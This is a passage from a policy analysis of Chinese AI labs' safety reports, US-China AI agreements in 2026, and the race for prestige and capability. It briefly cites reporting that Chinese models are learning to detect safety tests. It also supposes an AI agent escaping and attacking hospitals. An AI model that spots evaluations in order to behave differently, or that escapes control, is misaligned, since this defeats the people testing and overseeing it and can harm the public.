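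The evidence for rivalry with the United States is weaker. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and for more than three years afterward no major Chinese company published outside tests of frontier risks in a system card. In mid-2026, Clement Neo, a co-founder of the testing company Neo Research, still said that Chinese labs had concentrated on capability benchmarks while Western ones like Anthropic invested in alignment (The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). The American government also stopped publishing evaluations of American models before Chinese disclosure increased, so the two governments were not matching each other's openness. Chinese companies have borrowed the American format and may be competing with one another, since DeepSeek's assessment appeared three weeks after Tencent launched Hy4.

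Several of these motives could be at work together. The following evidence would help to separate them:

| Explanation | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with the United States | Chinese companies publish more soon after American ones do, and compare their results | They publish just as much when American companies publish less |
| Party control | Regulators receive far more results than the public does | Companies pay for tests that no regulator has asked for |
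| Sales abroad | Companies with the most foreign customers disclose the most | Companies that sell only in China disclose just as much |
| Alarm at incidents | Companies ordered their tests after April 2026 | They had ordered them earlier |

The contract dates would be especially useful, and companies could disclose them without revealing anything dangerous. On present evidence, the companies probably acted mostly out of alarm and a desire for foreign sales, while the state acted mostly out of a desire for control.

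### What Trump and Xi agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help if an American company's agent escaped and attacked Chinese hospitals. Beijing might take the attack for an act of war, and Washington would need a quick and credible way to explain.

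The November meeting in Shenzhen added little. China's official account had one line on AI, which said that the two countries should communicate more, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, but Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this.

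In November 2024, by contrast, President Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put the agreement in writing. Bessent's version covers far more weapons but contains no commitments. Neither meeting in 2026 produced a promise on safety spending, testing or limits on capability.

### Prestige and suspicion

China has been seeking influence over AI governance for years. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which objected to countries forming exclusive groups to hold others back. In March 2024 the United States won UN approval for a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with more than 120 co-sponsors. Less than four months later, China won approval for a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World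 AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai.

In these proposals, China mostly offers other countries access to AI. Free open-weight models are more valuable to them than a safety report, so leading in safety would probably bring China only a modest diplomatic advantage. But the United States has made that advantage easy to gain. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his country totally rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. China can therefore look responsible just by taking part in international talks. The United States could gain more from leading in safety, since most frontier developers are American and other governments want to know what those companies' models can do.

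Either country gains only if others believe its claims. Americans have reason to doubt China's, because Chinese companies answer to a government that tests models in private. Some in Washington even regard the Chinese government itself as the main AI risk. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast recorded after a two-week visit in July 2026, disputes the common American argument that safety rules are pointless because China will never slow down. The few new reports weaken that argument a little, but they can't show what China would do if slowing down meant losing the lead.

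Leikeji, a Chinese technology site, describes American safety reports as a publicity contest in which companies tell ever more dramatic stories about their own models. Since 2025, American officials have published safety findings almost exclusively about Chinese models while restricting China's access to chips. Several people told the Asia Society that these restrictions harm safety by leaving Chinese labs with fewer resources for testing. An American official would interpret that as a request for chips. The argument has some merit, but testing uses a small share of a developer's computing power, so a lab that wanted to test would usually have enough.

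Chinese developers' safety claims are in one way easier to check, because anyone can download V4 Pro or Hy4 and repeat the tests, while examining a closed American model requires its developer's permission. China could lose this advantage as its models become more powerful. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that policy analysts thought Beijing might soon have to weigh its support for open weights against the security risks. Closing the best models would keep them from criminals, but foreigners would then have to rely on Chinese companies' own claims about the models' safety.

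### Catching up all the while

The capability race has not slowed in China. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 impressed Silicon Valley by matching the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, while the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's newest models safely. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who estimated the American lead at six to nine months. When Tencent announced Hy4, it promised safety documents but led with the model's "significant leap in performance".

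Moonshot and Tencent held back one dangerous ability, which is more than a spending pledge would have required, but their new models were otherwise better than the ones they replaced. Zhipu's staged release delayed downloads of a finished model but gave its engineers no reason to stop work on the next one.
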